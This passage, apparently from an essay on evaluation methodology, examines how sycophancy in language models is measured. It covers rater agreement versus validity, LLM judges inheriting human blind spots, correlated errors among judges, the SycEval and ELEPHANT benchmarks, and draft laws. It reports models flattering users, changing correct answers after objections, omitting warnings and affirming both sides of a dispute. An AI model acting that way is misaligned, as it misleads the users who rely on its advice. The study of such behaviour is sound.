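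Spencer also discusses an application of Hui and Walter's method to 411 trials for burglary and car theft, with the judge and the jury in place of the two tests. If a mistaken witness convinces both, the method will tend to count the defendant as guilty. He adds that people may disagree about the correct verdict when a defendant committed the crime but the evidence was too weak to prove it. Sycophancy presents the same difficulty. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails, and that defending the assumption requires a clear definition of the disease.

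Later models allow for some dependence, but the analyst has to know what kind to allow for. In medicine there may be a reason to expect dependence, since two tests may measure the same biomarker (*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*). In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show that if one assumes nothing about how the errors of several language models are related, the labels are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100%, because the models might be agreeing about something unrelated to the truth. Assuming that truly positive items get at least as many yes votes as the others does not help, because the numbers could still be equal.

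Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in anthropology in 1986, uses similar mathematics for a different purpose. An anthropologist asks members of a community the same questions, such as which illnesses are contagious, and uses their agreement to estimate both the community's answers and how well each person knows them. The theory also assumes that people answer independently, given the shared answer. But the anthropologist wants to know the shared answer even if a doctor would reject it. Applying the theory to Rosa, Tom and enough people like them would indicate that their community uses "sycophantic" for open flattery. This would be a correct finding about the community, but it wouldn't be evidence that the omissions are harmless.

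### Where shared errors come from

Training raters together can give them the same blind spot. If the trainer's examples are all gushing compliments, every rater learns to look for gushing compliments. Discussing practice items has a similar effect, so Nakamura and colleagues had their three human coders skip such discussions. This only partly addressed the problem, because the three coders were also the paper's authors and had prepared the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 language models they then tested.

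The shared influence is even stronger when a rater also wrote the rubric. For *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Okumura devised a four-level score for whether a model warns that a correlation may not be causal. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 replies, including its own. To check its scoring, Okumura scored 50 of the replies without seeing the model's scores, and the two reached a kappa of 0.786. This shows that the model applied the rubric much as he did. But if he overlooked some way of being cautious when he wrote the rubric, he probably overlooked it again when he applied it. All 50 replies also came from Claude Opus 4.7 under one of the two conditions, which Okumura acknowledges as a limitation.

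Raters may also share conventions without noticing them. Where people routinely soften criticism, all the raters may read "worth going over the monthly figures again" as a plain warning, while raters elsewhere may all read it as an evasion. Raters within each group would agree with one another. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, suspect this kind of problem in their own LLM-judge prompt, which treated explicit mention of a risk as evidence of concern. They call this an Anglo-American convention and note that European regulatory writing often expresses concern through procedural or precautionary language instead.

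The shared blind spot most specific to sycophancy arises because people like to be agreed with. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people comparing two replies tended to favour the one that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues also reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that people rated sycophantic replies about their own conflicts as higher in quality. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The company later explained that its tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

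These findings mostly concern people choosing the reply they prefer. A rater who is looking for sycophancy, and who isn't the one being flattered, should be better at spotting it. But a rater who shares the user's opinion may see a reply that endorses it as simply correct. If most raters share that opinion, they will all miss the same replies.

### How an LLM judge inherits the error

Suppose the developer builds an LLM judge and validates it against the majority vote of Rosa, Tom and their like-minded colleague. The judge flags 97% of the replies that the majority flagged and 3% of the others. Its kappa with the majority vote is 0.91, but it misses about half of the sycophantic replies.

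A better judge would fail the same validation. One that caught 95% of both the flattery and the omissions, and flagged 2% of the fine replies, would have a kappa of only 0.51 with the vote. The developer would reject it for too many apparent false alarms, although almost all of those flags would be correct. Since developers try several prompts and keep the one that agrees best with people, validation will favour prompts that give the judge the same blind spot as the raters.

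Statistical correction doesn't remove the problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw score is biased and corrects it by using a human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge is right about each kind of answer. For instance, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones will overstate a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understate it above that. The correction is valuable when the human labels are right, but in this section's example it would turn the judge's raw rate of 22% into the 20% that the human majority would have reported, when the true rate under the broad definition is 40%.

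### How far language models make the same mistakes

Using several LLM judges from different companies would seem to offer more independence, and researchers have recently measured how much it provides. They usually express the result as an *effective number* of judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, then

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Ten raters count as ten independent raters only if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0). If r is above zero, the effective number of raters cannot exceed 1/r, however many are added. The correlation between Rosa's and Tom's errors is 0.82, so any number of raters like them would count as at most about 1.2 independent ones.

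In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the 94% that Kohli calculates for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. Combining the models' votes with Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse, at 70.7%.

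Some of these shared errors may be differences in definition. On items that every model got wrong, about half of the confusions came from choosing "contradiction" too often, so the models may have understood that word more broadly than the annotators did. The reference answers also hide any blind spot that the 100 people shared, and a model that avoided it would have lost marks.

More capable models do not seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of replies from a benchmark that specifies which reply is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five smaller open-weight models,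 each with two prompts, had an error correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, though they were right much less often. On another benchmark, of safety preferences, the three leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, while their errors remained about as correlated (0.60).

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model provided only as much information as one to two independent ratings. It also found that a latent class model that did not account for this dependence underestimated error rates, as Spencer's result would suggest.

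None of these studies graded sycophancy, where the correlations could be higher or lower. Measuring them would require labels that everyone accepted as correct.

### Consistent scores that measure something else

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina compared a language model's scores of written submissions with survey answers from the same people. Their data came from a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, in which 348 respondents supplied both. A Qwen model read each submission and scored concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability from 0 to 5. Across five runs, the intraclass correlation was above 0.99 for every score, but the correlations with the survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

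Business associations put much more emphasis on risks in their submissions than in their survey answers, while public authorities did the reverse. This is probably because the prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, whereas the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. A trade body can write ten pages about risk because regulators expect it to. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, and people may shade their survey answers too, so the low correlations do not prove that the model misread the submissions. They do show that the scores were a very poor estimate of how worried respondents said they were, a problem that could not be detected from the five nearly identical runs.

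*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) compared expert and model ratings of the quality of classroom teaching, on which the experts had very low reliability. One family of models looked "super-human" by the standard metrics. After allowing for error in the human labels, Hardy found that the models relied on spurious correlations and that both models and humans showed racial biases that were not random. The experts' low agreement had not prevented this bias, since raters can disagree at random about most things and still be biased in the same direction. On some tasks, the models could still have cut human costs by 80% while reducing bias.

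### Choosing other raters

A rater with a different background can expose a blind spot, but only if the researcher reads the disagreements. Suppose Nadia, who used to audit small businesses, grades the same 1,000 replies. She flags open flattery and fine replies at the same rates as Rosa and Tom, but she also flags 90% of the omissions. Her kappa with each of them is 0.50, so a team that drops raters for low agreement would drop her. If she stays and the team uses a majority vote, it catches only about 18 of the 200 omissions. But she is the only rater to flag about 174 of the replies, and 162 of those are omissions. Anyone who read a dozen of them would see that she was flagging replies that left something out.

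Raters who lack expertise can also share a blind spot. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 supportive conversations. They cite earlier research in which most people asked to write a comforting message wrote a moderately empathic one, and suggest that people who can't write a highly empathic message may not recognise one either. The crowdworkers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the experts' level. These results are a good reason to include experts, but experts trained in the same profession can share its habits, and a model that matches them may have picked up those habits too.

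Comparing raters reveals an error only when they disagree about it. If Nadia, Rosa and Tom all admire entrepreneurs, they might all miss that a model encourages people to start businesses they can't afford. And when raters disagree, their labels don't show who is right. For example, someone who accepts the narrow definition of sycophancy would say Nadia is making 180 mistakes.

Mixing strong and weak LLM judges can reduce shared errors but also lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were nearly unrelated to those of open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the weaker judges made more mistakes.

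Outside raters can show whether a rubric's authors rely on something they never wrote down, but they will not find a blind spot in the written text. If the rubric mentions only praise and compliments, new raters who follow it carefully will miss the same forms of the behaviour that its authors missed, and their high agreement will make the rubric look better than before.

### Planted cases and outside outcomes

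A researcher can also test raters on replies with a known fault, for example by taking 40 sound replies about business plans, deleting the sentence that warns of a loss, and mixing them in with the rest. Rosa and Tom would each flag about two of the 40, which would show, even allowing for chance, that they miss the great majority of such omissions. Adding the original replies would show whether a rater who flags the altered ones is responding to the deletion or flagging everything about business.

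Planted cases reveal only the faults that someone thought to plant, and a deleted warning may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own omissions. Planted cases also do not show how common a fault is. Chen and colleagues show that the true rate can be no higher than the share of items flagged divided by the lowest plausible share of true cases that raters catch. Rosa flags 21.2% of replies. If the researcher believes Rosa catches at least 95% of sycophantic replies, because she caught that share of planted flattery, the true rate can be at most 22%. If she catches at least half, the limit is 42%. If she catches only 5%, as she would if nearly all sycophancy took the form of omission, there is no useful limit.

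To find out how common the omissions are, someone has to read replies that the raters passed. Rosa leaves 788 replies unflagged, of which 200 are sycophantic, so a careful reader who knew about omissions would find about 25 sycophantic replies in a random sample of 100 from that group. This would be a better use of money than hiring a third rater like Rosa. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. But if Rosa and Tom choose which labels to trust, the set will contain the mistakes they share.

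Outside outcomes do not depend on anyone's reading of the reply. The registrar's records exposed the graduates' missing grades, which further questioning would not have done. For the candle shop, a researcher could show the reply to people who know only what the owner knows about the plan, and ask whether the shop would make or lose money each month. If most of them think it would make money, the reply has misled them, even if every rater found it honest and kind.

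Outcomes are slow to collect and depend on more than the advice. A shop owner may sign a bad lease after excellent advice, or get bad advice and not sign because her sister talks her out of it. Outcomes are also relevant only to definitions of sycophancy that mention an effect. If readers of a gushing reply still work out that the shop would lose money, an outcome test will show no harm, even though the reply is sycophantic by any definition based on tone.

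## When the rubric is the only definition

In the 2025 version of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues report their annotators' agreement under the heading "Construct Validity". Three students and researchers who knew the project labelled 750 examples, 150 for each of five behaviours, after a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements. Cheng and colleagues also defend their definition in other ways, for instance by deriving it from Goffman's theory of face. The kappas, though, are evidence of reliability, and getting from there to validity takes an argument that researchers seldom write out:

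1. Raters who use the rubric agree about which replies are sycophantic.
2. The rubric defines sycophancy.
3. Therefore the study measures sycophancy.

Researchers who say that their rubric "defines" a behaviour may be stipulating a meaning, as in "for this study, a sycophantic reply is one that opens with a compliment". The rubric then can't be wrong about what the word means, because the researchers chose the meaning. But the study measures only opening compliments, and the researchers could have written "type 7 reply" throughout without changing a single label. Few people would care if a developer announced that type 7 replies had fallen by half. They care when the announcement is about "sycophantic" replies because they take the word in its ordinary sense, which the stipulation set aside.

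Alternatively, the researchers may be claiming that the rubric describes what other people already call sycophancy. That claim would be useful, but it could be false, and the raters' agreement does not support it.

Many definitions in this field fall between these two. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used *explication* to mean replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. The three-condition rule that Li and colleagues propose is an explication, since it keeps much of the ordinary meaning of sycophancy and is meant to make it more precise. Agreement between raters is good evidence that a definition is exact, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether it is similar to the old concept or useful.

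### Can a procedure define a concept?

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the best-known defence of defining a concept by the procedure used to measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, length is whatever one finds by laying measuring rods end to end, and there is no further question of whether the rods measure *real* length. The idea appealed to psychologists, one of whom, Edwin Boring, had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test.

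An operationalist about sycophancy would say that SycEval's rate is clear and reproducible, and that anyone who dislikes it can propose another procedure. This avoids a lot of fruitless argument about what sycophancy really is. But Bridgman also held that different procedures give different concepts, which strictly ought to have different names, and AI researchers usually don't accept this. By that standard, SycEval and ELEPHANT can neither contradict nor support each other. Even ELEPHANT would need a second name, because the 2025 version scored five behaviours and Ye and colleagues describe the later version as having four dimensions. Researchers who use the word "sycophancy" for all of these procedures are relying on a meaning that does not come from any of them.

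The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out what to do in that situation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Someone who designs a test of anxiety uses "anxiety" to mean more than a score on that test. They also expect anxious people to avoid certain situations or sleep badly, for example. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected connections a *nomological network*, and proposed validating a test by checking predictions derived from it. A failed prediction may mean that the test is bad, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was badly designed. Validation is therefore gradual, and a single coefficient is not enough to complete it.

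A sycophantic model can be expected to side with whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this by giving models both sides of the same moral conflict, each told by a user who took that side. The models affirmed both users in 48% of cases. Some conflicts have no guilty party, so a few of these double affirmations may have been fair. Still, the test showed that the models' judgement followed the user without anyone having to decide who was right, which is better evidence than any kappa that the benchmark is related to sycophancy.

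An operationalist can fairly answer that a network of predictions requires a theory, and that there is hardly any theory of sycophancy in language models. Without a theory, validation can turn into collecting correlations and counting the favourable ones as support. Some evidence also suggests that "sycophancy" covers more than one behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), who found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separable representations inside models, and that researchers can increase or decrease one without changing the other. A score that adds agreement to praise may therefore combine two different quantities.

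### Why researchers revise their rubrics

Researchers' habits suggest that they do not treat the rubric as the definition. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners building LLM judges with a tool called EvalGen. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but worked out what those criteria were by grading. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model did. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*.

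Practitioners have since built methods around it. In their online guide *LLM Evals*, Shankar and the engineer Hamel Husain now advise developers to read outputs and name the failures before writing any evaluator, which is similar to how Mina and Joel began their codebook. For most small and medium-sized companies, they recommend that one expert decide what counts as a failure, so that there is no second rater to disagree. Cheng and colleagues also developed their judge prompts through use, starting with definitions from the literature and adding examples of each behaviour as needed.

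Suppose Rosa's rubric counts any reply that opens with a compliment as sycophantic. It flags "Lovely font, but this shop will bankrupt you," so she adds an exception. If the rubric were the definition of sycophancy, that reply would have been sycophantic and she would have had nothing to correct. Her revision makes sense only if she already had some idea of sycophancy that the rubric didn't match. That idea may be vague, and other people may not share it, but it was what she was trying to measure.

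### Rules for raters and opinions from raters

The instructions determine whether agreement between raters is evidence of a shared concept. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish *prescriptive* annotation, in which raters apply one view set by the researchers, from *descriptive* annotation, in which raters give their own. They had people label the same Twitter posts for hate speech under different instructions. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.2 among those giving their own opinion and nearly 0.8 among those following detailed guidelines. A short definition of hate speech produced no more agreement than asking for opinions.

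The two kappas measure different things about the same posts. The lower one roughly indicates how far these people share an idea of hate speech, and the higher one shows that the guidelines are clear enough to follow. A platform that has to enforce a policy consistently should want prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should want descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one approach and state which they chose.

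The stipulation problem arises when researchers collect prescriptive labels and draw a descriptive conclusion. Annotators who have practised with a rubric can no longer show that people recognise the behaviour without one. That requires readers who have never seen the rubric, and agreement among them would be evidence about the word's meaning. The 106 experts in Ye and colleagues' survey gave descriptive ratings, and one expert's ratings poorly predicted another's.

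### Are these concepts essentially contested?

People may never agree on a definition. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes over words, such as "art" and "democracy", are endless yet reasonable. Such a concept is a term of praise for a complex achievement, people can weigh its parts differently, and changing circumstances can alter it. Each side knows that others contest its use, but all sides trace the concept back to an exemplar they accept, so they are arguing with each other rather than talking about different things.

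Honesty fits this description quite well. It is a term of praise that includes truthfulness, sincerity and candour. A doctor who says nothing false but lets a patient go on hoping will strike some people as honest and others as dishonest, because they rank those qualities differently. More information about the conversation would not necessarily make them agree.

Sycophancy fits Gallie's account less well. He was writing about valued achievements, and sycophancy is a term of condemnation, although one could treat it as the failure of an achievement such as candour. It does have something like a shared exemplar, since experts in the survey gave their highest rating to changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects. But much of the dispute looks like ordinary ambiguity, and researchers would have less to argue about if one wrote "caving" and another wrote "flattery".

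The word "excessive" would remain. It appears in Cheng and colleagues' definition, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that uses "excessively and/or uncritically". How much comfort is excessive is a question of value. Ye and colleagues find a similar difference between companies. They read OpenAI's documents as describing sycophancy mainly as a failure to be an accurate source of information, and Anthropic's as describing it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts. A rubric can clearly state one position in this dispute, but high agreement among raters would not show that the position is correct.

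### How Gemini came both first and last

The original papers make Ye and colleagues' example of Gemini's opposite ranks on SycEval and ELEPHANT less tidy.

The two studies tested different models. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro. Cheng and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini-1.5-Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini-1.5-Pro. They write that their result reverses *SycEval*'s finding about Gemini-1.5-Flash, but *SycEval* did not test that model.

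SycEval's headline figure also combines "progressive" changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, with "regressive" changes in the other direction.

| Measure | Gemini model | Result | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, all changes of answer | 1.5 Pro | 62.47% | Highest of 3 |
| SycEval, wrong to right | 1.5 Pro | 53.22% | – |
| SycEval, right to wrong | 1.5 Pro | 9.25% | Lowest of 3 |
| ELEPHANT, average over advice questions | 1.5 Flash | 61% | Lowest of 8 |
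| ELEPHANT, clears a user whom the forum blamed | 1.5 Flash | 18% | Lowest of 8 |
| ELEPHANT, blames a user whom the forum cleared | 1.5 Flash | 47% | Highest of 8 |

Gemini had the highest overall sycophancy rate in SycEval, but most of its changed answers went from wrong to right. Its lead was also small, with ChatGPT-4o lowest at 56.71%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, uses SycEval but focuses on changes from right to wrong. On that measure, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the three models, so the reversal disappears.

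Even the lower figure needs care, because both rates are shares of the same total. Suppose two models change their answer 60% of the time when a user objects, whether their first answer was right or wrong. If one starts out right on 80% of questions, 48% of all its cases will be regressive and 12% progressive. If the other starts out right on 20%, the percentages swap. Both models give way equally often, and their rates differ only because their initial accuracy does.

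ELEPHANT's low figure for Gemini has a similar weakness, because a model that blamed everyone would score zero for this kind of sycophancy. In the forum test that allowed only a one-word verdict, Gemini rarely cleared users whom the forum had blamed, but it also blamed nearly half of those whom the forum had cleared. GPT-4o cleared 52% of the users the forum had blamed and blamed only 5% of those the forum had cleared. Gemini's low figure may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to blame users, rather than a lack of sycophancy.

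The example is therefore weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things, though they may well do so. A better example comes from a single research group. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 paper, Mistral-7B was among the most socially sycophantic models on advice questions. In a 2026 study in *Science*, also led by Cheng, Mistral-7B endorsed users' actions less often than the other ten models, according to The Decoder, though still 38 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The first study's figure averages several ways of sparing a user's feelings and the second's counts endorsements, so a model can easily score high on one and low on the other.

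The sycophancy ranking has changed again with newer models. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which used ten LLM evaluators, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least. A claim that "Gemini" is or isn't sycophantic therefore needs to include the model version and the measure used.

### The precedent in psychiatry

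Psychiatrists faced the same problem much earlier, and two of them often gave the same patient different diagnoses. In 1974 Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss, the statistician who developed Fleiss' kappa, reanalysed studies of psychiatric diagnosis and found satisfactory agreement for only three broad categories, including alcoholism.

Spitzer then led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria. To diagnose a major depressive episode, a clinician had to find low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight listed symptoms lasting two weeks, and rule out certain other explanations. This rubric gave clinicians and researchers a shared definition. It also allowed two patients to receive the same diagnosis without sharing any of the eight symptoms.

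Agreement has remained uneven across diagnoses. In the field trials for DSM-5, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, which is a harder test than reading the same transcript. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. It classes kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 as "good", whereas Landis and Koch's bands would class them as "moderate".

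The more serious criticism concerned validity, and it would have applied even if every kappa had been 0.9. In April 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote that the manual's strength was reliability and that "the weakness is its lack of validity". Clinicians used the terms in the same way, but the terms were based on clusters of symptoms and might not correspond to distinct illnesses. Spitzer and Fleiss had themselves warned that a reliable system need not be valid. The mistake was to treat the categories as established because trained clinicians could apply them consistently.

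Agreement between raters doesn't show that their rubric is a good one. DSM-IV excluded most people who had lost a loved one within the past two months from a diagnosis of major depression, and DSM-5 removed that exclusion in 2013. Two clinicians interviewing a widow six weeks after her spouse died could both have concluded that she did not have major depression under DSM-IV, and that she did under DSM-5. To decide which edition was better, psychiatrists had to ask whether depression after a bereavement lasts as long, recurs as often and responds to the same treatment as other depression. Researchers can ask similar questions about a sycophancy rubric.

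### Testing a rubric without an answer key

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to validate a measure of sycophancy for conversations with no right answer. They recruited 877 people in three samples. Each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, to arrive at a scale of eight statements in three groups.

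| Factor | What the items ask about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Whether it supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points, or questioned the user's assumptions (the last two reversed) |
| Obsequiousness | Whether it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, or tried to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Whether it was enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user |

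The items are reasonably consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 in the second study and 0.83 in the third. This statistic, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha, measures how consistently a scale's items rank whatever is being rated. A very high value can mean that the items are redundant. The LLM evaluators in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* reached more than 0.99 on a six-item scale. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.94 between items, so the evaluators were nearly answering the same question six times. The value is high partly because the replies were written to range from non-sycophantic to "hyper-sycophantic", and large differences between replies raise Cronbach's alpha.

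A rubric should cover the main parts of the concept and leave out what doesn't belong. Coverage is uneven across the field. Of the 70 papers in Ye and colleagues' review, 44 dealt with models openly contradicting a correct answer to suit the user, and only one dealt with implicit deference to the user's abilities or status.

Rehani and colleagues began more broadly, with 30 items on nine themes drawn from earlier research and five dictionaries. All five dictionary definitions include seeking some advantage, and two explicitly include insincere praise. The first study included items on sincerity and naturalness, but Rehani and colleagues removed them because they caused problems in the reliability calculations and related inconsistently to the other items. The conversations in that study came from research on empathetic chatbots, and the chatbot was not told to flatter in any condition.

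Removing the items made the scale more consistent and moved it away from the dictionary definitions. This resembles what happened when Mina and Joel merged two codes they found hard to tell apart. One reasonable defence is Du and colleagues' argument that human sycophants act from self-interest, whereas AI systems have no intentions of their own. If so, a chatbot has no sincerity to rate. But sincerity is much of what separates a flatterer from an admirer, so a scale without it measures behaviour that looks like sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues say they do not know whether the scale would work on people.

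Excitement appears in none of the dictionary definitions, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that it is the factor least necessary to sycophancy, yet it makes up a quarter of the total score. Suppose one reply harshly criticises the candle-shop plan with great enthusiasm. It scores 1 on every item in the first two groups and 5 on excitement, for an average of 2.0. Another reply agrees with everything but without enthusiasm. It scores 5 on agreement and 1 on everything else, for an average of 2.5. The two averages differ by only half a point, so the total is a poor substitute for the three separate scores.

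Two measures of the same construct should give similar results. In their second and third studies, Rehani and colleagues prompted chatbots either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. They treated these prompts as ground truth because an earlier study had found that people saw large differences between the two kinds of chatbot. In the second study, the flattering chatbots scored 4.09 on average and the challenging ones 2.70, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations.

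This shows that the scale detects what the prompts asked for. But the prompts asked for agreement, flattery or challenge, and the items ask about agreement, flattery and challenge. A scale of plain agreeableness would have passed too. None of the agreement items asks whether the user's view deserved support, so a chatbot that backs a user who is right scores as high as one that backs a user who is wrong. Three LLM raters separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply, by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, which means only that they picked up the instruction more cleanly. (The paper gives one set of names for these models in its methods and another in its discussion.)

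Pulipaka and colleagues' 50 pairs of equally warm replies would be a harder test, because only one reply in each pair reaches the conclusion the facts support. Two measures can also agree because they share an error, or disagree because they measure different things, so Batzdorfer and Santagiustina recommend asking whether both refer to the same quantity before interpreting any correlation between them.

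A measure of sycophancy should not rise just because a reply is kind. Li and colleagues try to prevent this with a rule that warmth and empathy never count as sycophancy by themselves. They argue that better detectors cannot find the boundary until someone has specified it. Rehani and colleagues left the boundary unspecified and measured how overall scores correlated with perceived empathy. The correlation was 0.32 in their second study and 0.24 in their third, so the scale measures something besides empathy.

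The three factors differ widely, however, in how they relate to empathy. Obsequiousness was almost unrelated to it, with correlations of 0.09 and −0.06. Excitement correlated with empathy at 0.45 in both studies, more strongly than with the other two sycophancy factors (between 0.26 and 0.37). The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended in 1959 that a measure should correlate more strongly with other measures of its own construct than with measures of different ones. Excitement does not meet that standard here. Short scales produce noisier scores, which probably accounts for some of the gap, but these results give as much reason to count excitement as part of empathy as part of sycophancy.

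People worry about sycophancy because of how it may affect users, so a good measure should help predict those effects. The total score had almost no relation to whether readers said they would use the chatbot, with a correlation of −0.01 in both studies. It hides two opposite relations, because readers were more willing to use excited chatbots and less willing to use obsequious ones. They were also rating other people's conversations, and Rehani and colleagues do not know whether the scale would work for people rating their own.

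Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) that separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. The Social Sycophancy Scale has items about flattery and agreement but none about leaving out inconvenient facts, so it might predict enjoyment well but miss much of what changes people's minds. A researcher could test this by scoring conversations on the scale and then measuring what the users believe and decide.

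The scale's three-part structure is useful in itself. In the third study, a three-factor model fitted the ratings significantly better than a one-factor model. A single underlying quality also fitted the expert survey badly. The two groups worked from different items, but both separated behaviours that a single score would combine.

### Laws that define sycophancy by its effects

Legislators have proposed defining sycophancy by its effects on users. Ye and colleagues, writing in May 2026, report that California's SB 1119 defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice", and that New York's A10379 and California's AB 2392 use similar language. All three were proposals at the time.

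Stipulating a definition is less of a problem in a statute than in a benchmark, because a legislature has the authority to decide what a term means within an act, and courts will apply that meaning even if it differs from the dictionary's. But a definition based on effects leaves open which replies have those effects, and Ye and colleagues note that the bills do not specify them. If only effects matter, a chatbot that frightened a user out of a sensible decision would be "excessively sycophantic" even though it flattered nobody, while a gushing reply that the user laughed off would not be.

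Scores on SycEval or ELEPHANT also wouldn't show whether a company complied, unless someone first showed that the behaviour they count impairs people's decisions. A regulator could ask Rosa and Tom to read transcripts and mark the replies likely to impair decisions, but even if they agreed very well, their marks would be predictions. To test their prediction about the candle-shop reply, the regulator would need to know whether people who receive replies like that one recheck their figures before they sign.
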